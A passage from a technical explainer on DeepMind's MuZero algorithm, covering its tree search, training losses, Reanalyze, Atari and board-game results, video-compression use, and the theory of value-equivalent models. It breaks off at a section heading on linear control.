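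MuZero is still given some of the rules, since the environment provides the legal moves in the actual position and the winner at the end. But it has no way to find out where a move leads without playing it, which AlphaZero's search requires. MuZero also covers more kinds of task. AlphaZero was designed for two-player games with a single result at the end, while MuZero also handles single-player tasks, rewards of any size along the way, and discounting.

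### Searching the tree

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of latent states. The root is $s^0$, and each branch is an action. For every branch, MuZero stores the number of visits $N$, the average value $Q$, the prior $P$, the predicted reward and the next latent state. It builds the tree by running a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation goes down the tree, adds one new latent state at the bottom, and uses the result to update $N$ and $Q$ along the path it took.

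On the way down, the program picks the action with the highest score at each latent state $s$. If $n$ is the total number of visits to all actions from $s$, the score of action $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{P(s,a)\,\sqrt{n}\;C(n)}{1 + N(s,a)} \qquad \text{with} \qquad C(n) = c_1 + \log\Big(1 + \frac{n+1}{c_2}\Big)$$

$Q$ is higher for actions that have done well so far. The rest is an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions with a high prior and shrinks as an action is visited more often. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$, as in AlphaZero.

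Suppose a latent state has had 40 visits, 30 to action A and 10 to action B. Five other actions have no visits, and each has a prior of 0.02. Then $\sqrt{n}$ is 6.32 and $C(n)$ is 1.252.

| Action | Average value | Prior | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 × 6.32 / 31 × 1.252 = 0.13 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 × 6.32 / 11 × 1.252 = 0.29 | 0.79 |
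| Each of the others | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 × 6.32 / 1 × 1.252 = 0.16 | 0.16 |

The search chooses B, although A has the higher average, because it has visited B much less. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the search would choose it four times in a row and then return to A. The prior determines how soon the search tries an untried action. If a single action with a prior of 0.1 replaced the five other actions, it would score 0.792, just above B's 0.788, and the search would try it now.

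The logarithm barely matters in searches of this size. It adds 0.002 to $c_1$ after 40 visits and 0.04 after 800. After 20,000 it would add about 0.7, which would keep a very long search from settling too early on one move.

The formula assumes that values lie between 0 and 1. Atari values can be in the thousands, and the bonus would then be too small to matter. If A were worth 210 points and B 200, the scores would be 210.13 and 200.29, and the search would not return to B. Rescaling by the highest possible score would solve this, but someone would have to supply that number for each game. MuZero instead uses the smallest and largest values found so far in the current tree:

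$$\bar Q(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

If the values in the tree run from 150 to 250, then 210 becomes 0.6 and 200 becomes 0.5, as in the table.

Each simulation moves down the tree until it reaches an action with no stored result. It then calls $g$ once to get the reward and the new latent state, and $f$ once to get the prior and value for that state. The search adds the new state to the tree with zero visits for each of its actions. Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search played random moves from this point to the end of the game, but MuZero uses the value $v$ instead.

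The result then travels back up. For a simulation that ended $l$ steps below the root, the estimated return from step $k$ is

$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma r^{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1} r^l + \gamma^{l-k} v^l$$

MuZero updates the running average of each action on the path with that action's estimate. Board games have no intermediate rewards and no discount, so the estimate is the value of the last state on the path. If the simulation through B ended in a latent state worth 0.8 to the player choosing between A and B, B's average would rise from 0.5 to (10 × 0.5 + 0.8) / 11 = 0.53. A value of 0.1 would instead lower it to 0.46.

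When the simulations are done, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into a search policy $\pi$. It uses visits instead of average values because one lucky simulation can give an action a high average, while an action collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well. A temperature $T$ controls how strongly the agent prefers the most visited action:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

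With 30 visits to A and 10 to B, MuZero chooses A with probability 75% at $T = 1$, 90% at $T = 0.5$ and 99% at $T = 0.25$. In Atari, it uses a temperature of 1 for the first half of training, 0.5 for the next quarter and 0.25 for the last, so it explores less as it improves. After each move, it observes the real result and starts a new search from there.

The search outputs only the search policy and an average value for the root, written $\nu$, and MuZero saves both for training. Unlike Dyna and SimPLe, MuZero does not train the policy on simulated experience.

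### Training along real games

MuZero learns its model, policy and value function together, from its own play. Many copies of the agent play with a recent version of the network, refreshed every 1,000 training steps, and store the observations, actions, rewards, search policies and search values in a replay buffer. The buffer holds the latest million games for a board game and 125,000 sequences of 200 moves for an Atari game. Each board game used 1,000 of Google's machine learning chips for play and 16 for training. Each Atari game used 32 for play and 8 for training, because its searches are shorter and its dynamics function is small.

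To train, the program picks a stored position at time $t$ and encodes it with $h$. It then applies $g$ five times, using the five actions that the agent actually took next. In Atari, where each action lasts four frames, this covers a third of a second. No search takes place in this step, and there is only one sequence of latent states. The program calls $f$ at the starting state and after every step, which gives six policies and six values, while $g$ gives five rewards. Each prediction has a target from the stored game:

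$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each of the three losses $\ell$ compares a target with the prediction beside it. The reward target $u$ is the real reward, the policy target $\pi$ is the search policy from that moment of the game, and the value target is $z$. The last term discourages large network weights $\theta$. The 2019 paper starts the reward sum at $k = 0$, but no reward exists before the first action. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) starts it at $k = 1$, as here.

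The policy loss is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$, which is smallest when the prior equals the search policy. Suppose the search above stopped after its 40 simulations, with a search policy of 75% for A and 25% for B. The prior of 0.5 and 0.4 gives a loss of 0.75, and a prior equal to the search policy would give 0.56. Training therefore shifts the prior towards the search policy. The next search starts from a better prior, reaches good moves sooner, and produces a better target.

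In board games the value target is the final result, −1, 0 or 1. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so MuZero uses the next $n$ real rewards and then the search value:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

The Atari agent uses $n = 10$. In a smaller example with $n = 3$, if the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, the discount factor is 0.997, and the search value after them is 20, the target is 1 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.994 × 2 + 0.991 × 20 = 22.8. Only 3.0 of this comes from real rewards, and the rest is an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, most of the target is wrong, but the estimate becomes more accurate as later targets carry back information about later rewards.

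None of the targets is a next state, so the dynamics function learns transitions only through the gradient, which determines how to change each weight and passes backward through the chain. If the value predicted after five steps is too high, the gradient passes back through $f$, the five applications of $g$, and $h$, and the weights of all three are adjusted. Board games have no reward loss either, so everything $g$ learns about chess comes from predicting moves and results.

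The early steps of the chain receive corrections from all the later predictions as well as their own, and these would pile up without an adjustment. Each time the gradient enters $g$, MuZero halves it, so equal corrections from five steps add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16, or less than two, instead of five. MuZero also divides each loss by the number of steps and rescales the numbers in every latent state to between 0 and 1.

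MuZero trains only on the sequence of actions that the agent took, unlike TreeQN, which sends gradients through the whole tree. MuZero's search also follows many other sequences, and the network has to generalise to those from what it has learned about actions taken in similar situations.

### Values of very different sizes

A bonus in one game can be thousands of times larger than a point in Pong, and targets that vary this much are hard for a network to learn. DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Observe and Look Further* that clipping can change which policy is best. For example, in a bowling game with clipped rewards, knocking down one pin earns the same reward as knocking down all ten.

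They compressed the values instead, with a function that grows roughly like a square root:

$$\mathrm{scale}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\big) + \epsilon x$$

MuZero uses this function with $\epsilon = 0.001$ for its Atari rewards and values. It turns 1 into 0.42, 100 into 9.1 and 10,000 into 109. The small term $\epsilon x$ keeps the inverse from being too sensitive to errors.

The network then represents the compressed number as probabilities over the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300, with one output for each. The value target of 22.8 from the earlier example compresses to 3.9, so its target probabilities are 0.1 for 3 and 0.9 for 4. To recover a value, MuZero averages the whole numbers, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and undoes the compression. This range can represent values up to about 58,700. Schrittwieser and colleagues found this method more stable than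 squared error when rewards and values vary in size. MuZero keeps squared error for board games because their values stay between −1 and 1.

Compression distorts values when outcomes are uncertain, because averaging compressed numbers gives too little weight to large outcomes. Pohlen and colleagues proved that their method leaves the best policy unchanged in a deterministic environment, but their proof doesn't cover random ones. If a position leads to 0 or 100 points with equal probability, the compressed values are 0 and 9.15 and their average is 4.57, which converts back to about 30 points instead of the true average of 50. A planner would then prefer a guaranteed 40 points to the gamble. The distortion is small when the possible outcomes are close together.

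### The latent state is free

Learned models usually have a loss that compares the latent state with something outside the network, such as the observation, but MuZero has no such loss. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the common template as an encoder, a component that tracks the history, a latent dynamics model, and a decoder that reconstructs the observation. PlaNet follows this template. MuZero has no decoder, so its latent state can leave out anything that does not help to predict rewards, values and policies.

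MuZero has no consistency loss either. After the agent takes an action, MuZero can compute the new latent state by applying $g$ to the old latent state and the action, or by applying $h$ to the new observation. Training gives the two resulting vectors the same policy and value targets but doesn't require the vectors themselves to be equal. They can be completely different without increasing the loss, as long as both lead to the right predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this freedom, so that the network could learn whatever internal rules made its planning most accurate.

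Finding out what a latent state contains takes extra work. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an added decoder, on board games and on Atari games including Pong, and compared the decoded images with the real ones. It also played these versions against ordinary ones to check whether the extra training had changed how well the program played.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) used a latent state of only four numbers, small enough to plot. The task was MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Before training, nearly all latent states lay in the same place. After training, they were spread out, and states with similar values lay close together. MountainCar has only one goal and one starting region, so states with similar values are usually only a few moves apart. The plots therefore can't show whether the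 network had grouped the states by value or by how the car moves between them.

### Reanalyze

Search takes most of the computation in MuZero, and stored search results go out of date. Suppose an early search of some position gave action A a probability of 75% and action B 25%, but the network has since learned that B wins. Training on the old result would still teach the network to prefer A. Reanalyze, a variant in the 2019 paper, searches stored positions again with the latest network and trains on the new results, which might give B 80%. The observations, actions and rewards in the buffer stay the same.

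Ordinary experience replay also reuses old data, but it trains on the same target each time. Reanalyze produces a new target whenever it returns to a position, and the targets improve as the network does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls Reanalyze one of the main reasons MuZero-style agents can learn from little data. The two techniques work independently, and Schrittwieser and colleagues use both.

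In the 2019 version, a fresh search supplied the policy target for 80% of updates. The value target combined real rewards from five steps, instead of ten, with an estimate from a recent copy of the network. Standard MuZero drew 0.1 samples per stored state, so most states never started a training sequence, while this version drew 2. Reusing data this often can make a network memorise it, so Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the weight of the value loss to a quarter.

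Old games come from an older, usually weaker policy, which can mislead a learning agent. In their 2021 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues worked through what this does to each of the three targets:

- The policy target comes from a new search at the position itself, so it doesn't matter what the old policy did there.
- The reward depends only on the state and the action, so an old reward is still correct. But if an action never appears in the data, the model can't learn what it earns.
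- The value target includes several real rewards that followed the old policy's moves, so it can be too low or too high for the current policy.

They kept the five-step value target anyway because it worked better in their tests. They guessed that relying on the network's own estimates too early causes a larger error than relying on the old policy's rewards.

Searching an old position works the same way as searching a new one, so the machines that play the game can switch between the two without any change to the training code. Schrittwieser and colleagues call the share of targets that come from old positions the Reanalyse fraction. At 0%, the agent learns only from new play. Raising the fraction lets it learn from fewer games with the same total number of searches and updates. At 100%, it never plays and learns only from a fixed set of recorded games, a version they named MuZero Unplugged.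 The recordings can come from another program or from people.

Reanalyze can also concentrate on chosen games, such as the highest-scoring ones, which helps when rewards are rare. When a game has chance events, high scores are partly due to luck, so an agent that kept training on the highest-scoring games would learn values higher than ordinary play can be expected to achieve. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore recommend this approach mainly for deterministic environments.

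## What did MuZero achieve against planners and model-free agents?

MuZero played chess, shogi and Go at least as well as AlphaZero, which was given the rules, and its average Atari scores were higher than those of any earlier agent. But its median Atari score was only slightly higher than that of the best model-free agent, and in a few games it scored no better than random play.

### Board games

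For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for a million steps on batches of 2,048 positions. They measured its strength in Elo points, a rating scale based on the chance that one player beats another:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_b - e_a)/400}}$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two players' ratings. Equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead raises the higher-rated player's chance to 64%.

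MuZero matched AlphaZero's rating in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs running 800 simulations per move. In Go, MuZero used a smaller network, with 16 blocks of layers per position in the search tree compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the search tree may store useful computation. AlphaZero's network processes every simulated position from scratch, while MuZero's dynamics function starts from the previous position's latent state and can build on the computation already done.

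Eight hundred simulations take about a tenth of a second, much less than the minute per move AlphaZero had in its matches against Stockfish and Elmo. In Go, MuZero played about as well as a search using a perfect simulator when both had up to 10 seconds per move. The method does not directly apply to games with hidden information, such as poker.

The board-game result shows that MuZero could match AlphaZero without being given the rules. It does not show that MuZero needs less practice, because both programs learned from enormous numbers of games against themselves.

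### Atari with billions of frames

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on each of the 57 Atari games for a million steps, with batches of 1,024. Its final score in each game is an average over 1,000 episodes of up to 30 minutes.

| Agent | Learns a model? | Frames per game | Equivalent playing time | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | no | 37.5 billion | 20 years | 1,921% | 4,025% |
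| MuZero | yes | 20 billion | 11 years | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | no | 200 million | 39 days | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | yes | 200 million | 39 days | 731% | 2,169% |

When both were trained on billions of frames, MuZero's median score was only about 6% higher than R2D2's, though MuZero used just over half as many frames. Even this lead depends on a few games. The median of 57 games is the 29th-highest score, which for MuZero was River Raid at 2,041%. The 30th was Double Dunk at 1,976%.

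Scores also varied between training runs. Schrittwieser and colleagues repeated the training ten times on five games. In Seaquest the ten runs averaged 806,234 points with a standard deviation of 330,129, compared with 999,977 in the main results. In Q*bert they averaged 237,394 with a standard deviation of 193,266, compared with 72,276 in the main results. Using the ten-run averages for those five games lowers MuZero's median to 1,976%, about 3% above R2D2's. R2D2's scores may vary in the same way, so the two medians are too close to show which agent is better.

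The gap in the mean is wider, but more than a quarter of MuZero's mean comes from Time Pilot, Assault and Krull, where it scored between 25,000% and 28,500%.

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, but by their printed scores it won 41, lost 14 and tied exactly in Pong and Pitfall. Some wins were large, such as 243,401 against 42,282 in Ms. Pac-Man and 323,417 against 45,632 in River Raid. Others were negligible, such as 0 against −0.1 in Tennis. One of MuZero's worst losses was in Bank Heist, where it scored 1,279 against R2D2's 24,236.

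The emulator always responds in the same way to the same inputs, so an agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence of moves. To prevent this, Schrittwieser and colleagues started each test game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. They also tested MuZero from positions in games played by human experts. Its scores were usually lower there, for example 57 instead of 100 in Boxing, but it still beat both Ape-X and the human tester in 46 of the 57 games.

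MuZero also beat SimPLe, the earlier agent trained on predicted video, in every game where both had a score. But SimPLe had scores for only 36 games, and it learned from about 410,000 frames per game, while MuZero used roughly 50,000 times as many. The comparison shows how far the best model-based scores had risen since SimPLe, but not whether MuZero's kind of model learns more from the same data.

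### The computing budget

MuZero trained for 12 hours per Atari game, compared with five days for R2D2 and Ape-X and ten days for Rainbow. The agents ran on different hardware, so these times do not show how much computation each one used. MuZero ran on 40 chips at once, using 480 chip-hours per game and about 27,000 for all 57 games, which is more than three years on a single chip.

Much of this computation goes into search. MuZero makes one decision every four frames, so 20 billion frames contain five billion decisions. With 50 simulations per decision, it takes about 250 billion simulated steps per game.

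### The games where MuZero failed

MuZero did better than the human tester in 51 games and worse in the six below.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Ape-X | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,500 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,813 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 50 | 5,323 | 15,300 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,893 | 3,787 | 57 |
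| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −10,790 | −30,022 | −29,968 |

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) explains that the first four of these games are hard to explore because an agent may have to take hundreds of correct actions before it sees any positive reward. Solaris and Skiing instead require an agent to connect an action with a result that comes much later.

MuZero explores by sampling moves from its search policy, and it gets no bonus for reaching new situations. If it never finds a reward, all its reward and value targets are zero. A model that always predicts zero then fits these targets perfectly, and searching with that model gives no reason to prefer one action over another.

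In Skiing, the player has to pass through gates, and the five-second penalty for each missed gate comes only at the end. MuZero's discount factor is 0.997, so a penalty 1,000 actions away, or about a minute of play, counts for 5% of its size. R2D2 used the same discount factor and got almost the same score, which suggests that the model did not cause MuZero's poor result. When Badia and colleagues raised R2D2's discount factor to 0.9999, it beat the human tester in Skiing but became unstable across the full set of games.

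Very high scores can hide such failures in an average, so Badia and colleagues also report a capped mean, in which no game counts for more than 100% or less than 0%. On this measure of breadth, the model-free R2D2 scored 94.3% and MuZero 89.9%.

Agent57, their own model-free agent, reached 100% because it beat the human tester in all 57 games. It earns an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and adjusts its discount factor to each game. It needed 78 billion frames to pass the human tester in the last game, Skiing. Its median score of 1,933% was slightly lower than the one Schrittwieser and colleagues report for MuZero.

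Badia and colleagues list a median score of 2,382% and a mean of 5,662% for MuZero, both higher than in the MuZero paper. About two thirds of the difference in the mean comes from Beam Rider, which they list at 27,469%, ten times the 2,745% in the MuZero paper.

### Results with less data

At 200 million frames, MuZero's lead was much larger. The Reanalyze version, which searches stored positions again with the latest network, reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for LASER and 231% for Rainbow. It trained for the same number of steps and the same 12 hours as the 20-billion-frame version, so it used far more computation per frame.

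In their 2021 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues changed only the Reanalyse fraction, the share of training targets that come from old positions.

| Frames per game | Equivalent playing time | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 year | 1,332% | 4,094% |
| 200 million | 39 days | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 20 million | 4 days | 127% | 451% |

MuZero's scores fell steeply when its training data was cut from 200 million frames to 20 million, or four days' worth of play, but it still outscored the human tester in the median game. In Ms. Pac-Man, each equal gain in score required several times as much data as the one before.

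Results at 200 million frames are evidence that MuZero learned more from its data than the model-free agents of 2018 and 2019, but they don't show that the model was the reason, since the agents also differed in their networks and training methods. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) compared MuZero with a later model-free agent, MEME, a more efficient descendant of Agent57. At 200 million frames, MuZero had the higher median score, 1,006% against 848%, but MEME beat the human tester in more games, 54 against 49. MEME passed the human tester in all 57 games within 390 million frames.

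Neither MuZero paper reports a result on Atari 100k, which limits agents to two hours of gameplay. Even the 20-million-frame run used 50 times that much data. MuZero's sample efficiency therefore remained untested at that scale until EfficientZero used the benchmark in 2021.

MuZero also did well when it learned only from recorded data, without playing. This version, MuZero Unplugged, trained on recordings of a DQN agent in 46 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. It did at least as well as the DQN agent in 44 of the games. Its median score on the benchmark's normalised scale was 265%, compared with 156% for the best competing method, critic-regularised regression, which copies only the recorded actions it estimates to be good.

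Smaller sets of recordings gave mixed results. With 1% of the data, or 2 million frames, MuZero Unplugged scored 27,221 in Asterix, while three model-free methods all scored 600 or less. In Pong it lost badly, averaging −16.2, while conservative Q-learning, which deliberately keeps its value estimates low, scored 19.3. With 10% of the data, its Pong score rose to 15.6.

### Video compression

MuZero's main use outside games has been video compression. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) applied it to libvpx, a free program that compresses video in the VP9 format. For each frame, the program picks a whole number from 0 to 255, and lower numbers preserve more detail but use more bits. The whole video should stay within a target size, so bits used on an easy scene at the start are not available for a complicated one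 later. MuZero has to plan without a formula for how each choice affects later frames.

A single reward scale does not work for all videos, because some are much harder to compress than others. Mandhane and colleagues therefore had the agent compete with its own past results, using running averages of quality and excess size for each combination of video and target size. An attempt earns +1 if it does better than these averages and −1 if it does worse, and meeting the size limit takes priority over quality. Training used 20,000 short videos and 200 simulations per decision.

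"MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression" tested a MuZero agent on 3,062 five-second clips against the encoder's standard method for choosing how heavily to compress each frame. The paper also describes a second version of the agent, which could earn a reward for making the file smaller when it couldn't improve the quality.

| Measure | Standard method | MuZero | MuZero, second version |
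|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal quality, judged by pixel error | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bits saved at equal quality, judged by VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Videos over the target size | 64.0% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Videos over the target by more than 5% | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Videos within 5% of the target | 71.3% | 84.1% | 70.1% |

VMAF is a measure designed to match how people perceive quality. The savings were much smaller by that measure, probably because the agent's reward depended on pixel error.

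In one clip with a scene change near the end, the standard method ran out of bits and encoded the last frames badly. MuZero had saved some bits over the first 140 frames and kept reasonable quality to the end.

This success is only partial evidence for planning with a value-equivalent model. The agent searched only during training. Choosing the numbers has to be quick, so in the tests it took the action that its policy network rated most likely. Mandhane and colleagues also trained the network to predict several statistics of the encoding, besides the policy and value, and found these extra losses crucial for learning a model that the search could use.

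According to DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022), the system cut the bitrate by an average of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. Anton Zhernov, one of its developers, told Fortune (2022) that it was in use on most YouTube videos. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) describes an extension that also decides how to group frames and which to use as references. It mentions further savings but gives no figure.

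### Other applications

Fortune reported that the US Air Force used an open-source version of MuZero in late 2020 to control the radar on a modified U-2 aircraft.

*Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied MuZero to deciding which blocks of data a machine learning program should keep in a chip's fast memory, and when. The researchers framed this as a single-player game and added a mechanism that keeps the agent out of positions with no valid continuation. The agent improved on the existing method in 33 of 60 programs, with a maximum speedup of 87%. Its average speedup over all 60 was only 0.59%, which implies that it slowed some of the others down. A hybrid of the agent and the existing method ran the programs 4.05% faster on average.

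## Is the model that MuZero learns in fact value-equivalent?

MuZero's model is only approximately value-equivalent, and mostly for the moves that MuZero was already likely to make. In theory, MuZero's loss pushes the model towards value equivalence for the policy it currently follows. In tests on trained agents, the models fell short of value equivalence even for that policy when they simulated more than a few steps. They were less accurate still for unfamiliar policies, which a planner has to evaluate to find better moves.

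### What MuZero's loss guarantees

In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits how far the model can be from proper value equivalence. They measured this distance as the squared difference between a policy's true value function $v_\pi$ and the result of applying $K$ Bellman updates to it in the model, $\tilde{\mathcal T}^K_\pi v_\pi$, averaged over the states that the policy visits. The distance is zero if the model is properly value-equivalent for that policy.

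Their simplified loss $L$ keeps the squared errors of the predicted rewards and values and leaves out the policy loss. They also assume that the search's value estimate equals the network's own estimate $v$, and that $\pi$ itself generated the training data. The proof then has four steps:

1. The training targets are single outcomes, which vary by chance. The average squared error against varying targets is at least as large as the squared error against their average. The loss is therefore at least as large as the squared gaps between the average real and average predicted quantities.
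2. Of the $K+1$ value terms, the proof needs only those for the starting state and for the state after $K$ simulated steps. The starting term compares $v$ with $n$ real rewards followed by $v$. The final term makes the same comparison $K$ steps later, with the model supplying the state.
3. If the gap in the starting term is small, $v$ must be close to $v_\pi$. Its error is at most that gap divided by $1-\gamma^n$.
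4. The earlier inequality for imperfect value estimates then bounds the model's error by the error in $v$ plus the gaps in the final value term and the rewards.

Putting these together gives

$$\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal T}^{K}_\pi v_\pi \rVert^2 \;\le\; a\,(a+K+2)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[L], \qquad a = \gamma^K\,\frac{g+\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]$ is the average loss. The number $g$ comes from one more assumption, that the largest error in $v$ over all states is less than $g$ times its typical error over the visited states.

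The bound is loose. MuZero's Atari settings are $\gamma = 0.997$, $K = 5$ and $n = 10$. Even if $g$ is 1, its lowest possible value, the factor in front of the loss is about 4,760, so an average loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the typical error is below 6.9. If all the error in $v$ is in one state that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps, $g$ is at least 100, and the same loss allows an error of 336. In a game with chance events, the loss can't reach zero because the targets vary.

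A more serious limitation is that the result covers only the policy MuZero currently follows. In the earlier example with states A and B, suppose the agent always goes left in A and earns 5. A model can give this policy the right value and still predict anything for going right. A search in that model could miss a better move or choose a worse one. A general guarantee would need the model to give the right values for every deterministic policy.

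### Training on past policies

Grimm and colleagues could not train on every deterministic policy, so they added some that the agent had already followed. As MuZero trained, they regularly saved the parts of the network that turn a latent state into a policy and a value, and kept 128 of these copies. They used an extra loss to train the model's latent states to give the right values for the saved policies as well as the current one.

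The rewards in the data came from the current policy, so they differed slightly from those an old policy would have earned. To correct for this, Grimm and colleagues used V-trace, which gives less weight to what follows an action that the old policy would rarely have chosen.

They tested the change on all 57 Atari games with 500 million frames per game, 25 simulations per move and no replay buffer, and ran each version three times. The extra loss raised the median human-normalised score. Going by the printed averages, the version with the extra loss scored higher in 32 games and lower in 21, with four ties. A statistical test on the game scores gave a p-value of 0.044, so a difference this consistent would appear about 4% of the time if the extra loss had no effect.

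| Game | MuZero, their version | With past policies |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 151,639 | 571,829 |
| Seaquest | 27,530 | 141,725 |
| Breakout | 504 | 770 |
| Tennis | −23 | 0 |
| Pong | −7 | −6 |
| James Bond | 23,475 | 13,668 |
| Robotank | 53 | 25 |

This is weak support for the theory. Their basic MuZero was an unreliable baseline, since it lost at Pong and scored 0 in Freeway. They also compared only scores, without checking whether the extra loss had made the model's values more accurate. Predicting 128 extra value functions could have helped simply by giving the network more to learn from. Grimm and colleagues add that an ordinary replay buffer, which holds games played by older policies, may provide some of the same benefit.

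### Models that make random predictions

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic. A natural extension for games with chance events is a stochastic model, which draws one possible next state at random. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* shows that training such a model with MuZero's loss gives the wrong result, even with unlimited data.

The paper places several methods in one family of losses with two settings. The model simulates $m$ steps and reaches a state $\hat s_m$, while the real environment reaches $s_m$. The loss compares the value of the simulated state with a target made of $b$ real rewards and a value estimate $V^-$ from an older copy of the network:

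$$\Big( V(\hat s_m) - \big[\, r_{m+1} + \dots + \gamma^{b-1} r_{m+b} + \gamma^{b}\, V^-(s_{m+b}) \,\big] \Big)^2$$

| Model steps $m$ | Real rewards in the target $b$ | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or more | Temporal-difference learning, without a model |
| 1 or more | 0 | Farahmand's iterative method from 2018 |
| 1 or more | 1 or more | MuZero |

The researchers ask whether each loss is calibrated. A calibrated loss has its minimum at a correct model whenever the network can represent one. With a stochastic model and $b = 0$, the average loss works out as

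$$\big(\text{model's average value} - \text{true average value}\big)^2 + \text{variance of the model's values} + \text{constant}$$

The squared difference is the error that training should reduce, but the variance wrongly penalizes any model whose next states differ in value, including the true model.

The earlier action shows how much damage this does. It leads to state X, worth 10, with probability 0.4 and otherwise to states worth 0, so its true average is 4. The table leaves out the constant.

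| Model's probability of X | Average value | Squared error | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | 4 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The loss is lowest for a model that never predicts X, so a planner would value the action at 0.

The remedy is to draw several next states from the model, estimate the variance of their values and subtract it. An agent usually can't do this with a real environment, because it sees only one outcome of each action, but it can sample its own model repeatedly. Averaging the samples without subtracting anything helps only partly. With four samples, the best probability for X in this example would be 0.37 instead of 0.4.

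MuZero's choice of $b \ge 1$ adds another problem, because the same loss also trains the value function. Suppose the model is perfect and draws X, while the real game went to Y. The loss pulls the value of X towards what followed Y. Over many samples it pulls the values of X, Y and Z towards their average of 4, although X is worth 10. Subtracting the variance cannot fix the values of individual states. The researchers recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with ordinary temporal-difference learning.

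This affects stochastic versions of MuZero but not the original, whose deterministic model has no variance to penalise. According to the paper, a 2022 extension of MuZero by Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues uses a stochastic model but keeps the loss unchanged.

### Can a deterministic model be enough?

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* proves that a deterministic model can get its values right in a random environment, at least for one step. The average value of the possible next states lies between the lowest and highest values of any state. If the states form one connected space and values change smoothly across it, some state must have exactly that average value, just as a road that climbs from sea level to 10 metres must pass through 4 metres. The model can predict that state as the next one every time.

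The proof assumes that the transition probabilities and the value function are continuous and that the encoder gives every state its own latent state, so it doesn't cover the example with only X, Y and Z. The theorem also covers only one step and one value function. A state with the right value may still lead to quite different states at the next step, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a planner that searches five steps ahead. The researchers stress that the right model may be hard to learn even if it exists.

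The experiments tested the theory on small random problems called Garnets, with 50 states and 10 possible successors for each. The policy was fixed and the rewards were known, so the only task was to estimate values. The models had too little capacity to represent the full transition table, and a temperature setting controlled how random the transitions were. When transitions were almost deterministic, correcting the loss made no difference for the version with $b = 0$. With more randomness, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in the deterministic problems, because its error depends on the model's randomness and the models started out very random.

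They then ran a larger test on seven simulated control tasks, three with a humanoid and four with a dog. The agents learned a latent model, searched with it before acting, and trained on its predictions. All of them had an additional consistency loss.

On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss and made less difference to the loss with $b = 0$. A deterministic model with $b = 0$ did best overall. On the dog tasks, the correction mattered less, but stochastic models beat deterministic ones, even though the simulator is deterministic. The researchers' explanation is that a noisy model is harder to exploit, as Ha and Schmidhuber found in Doom. Across both sets of tasks, $b = 0$ did better than the MuZero-style $b = 1$. The tests did not include Atari or any board game.

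### Linear control, where the method provably works

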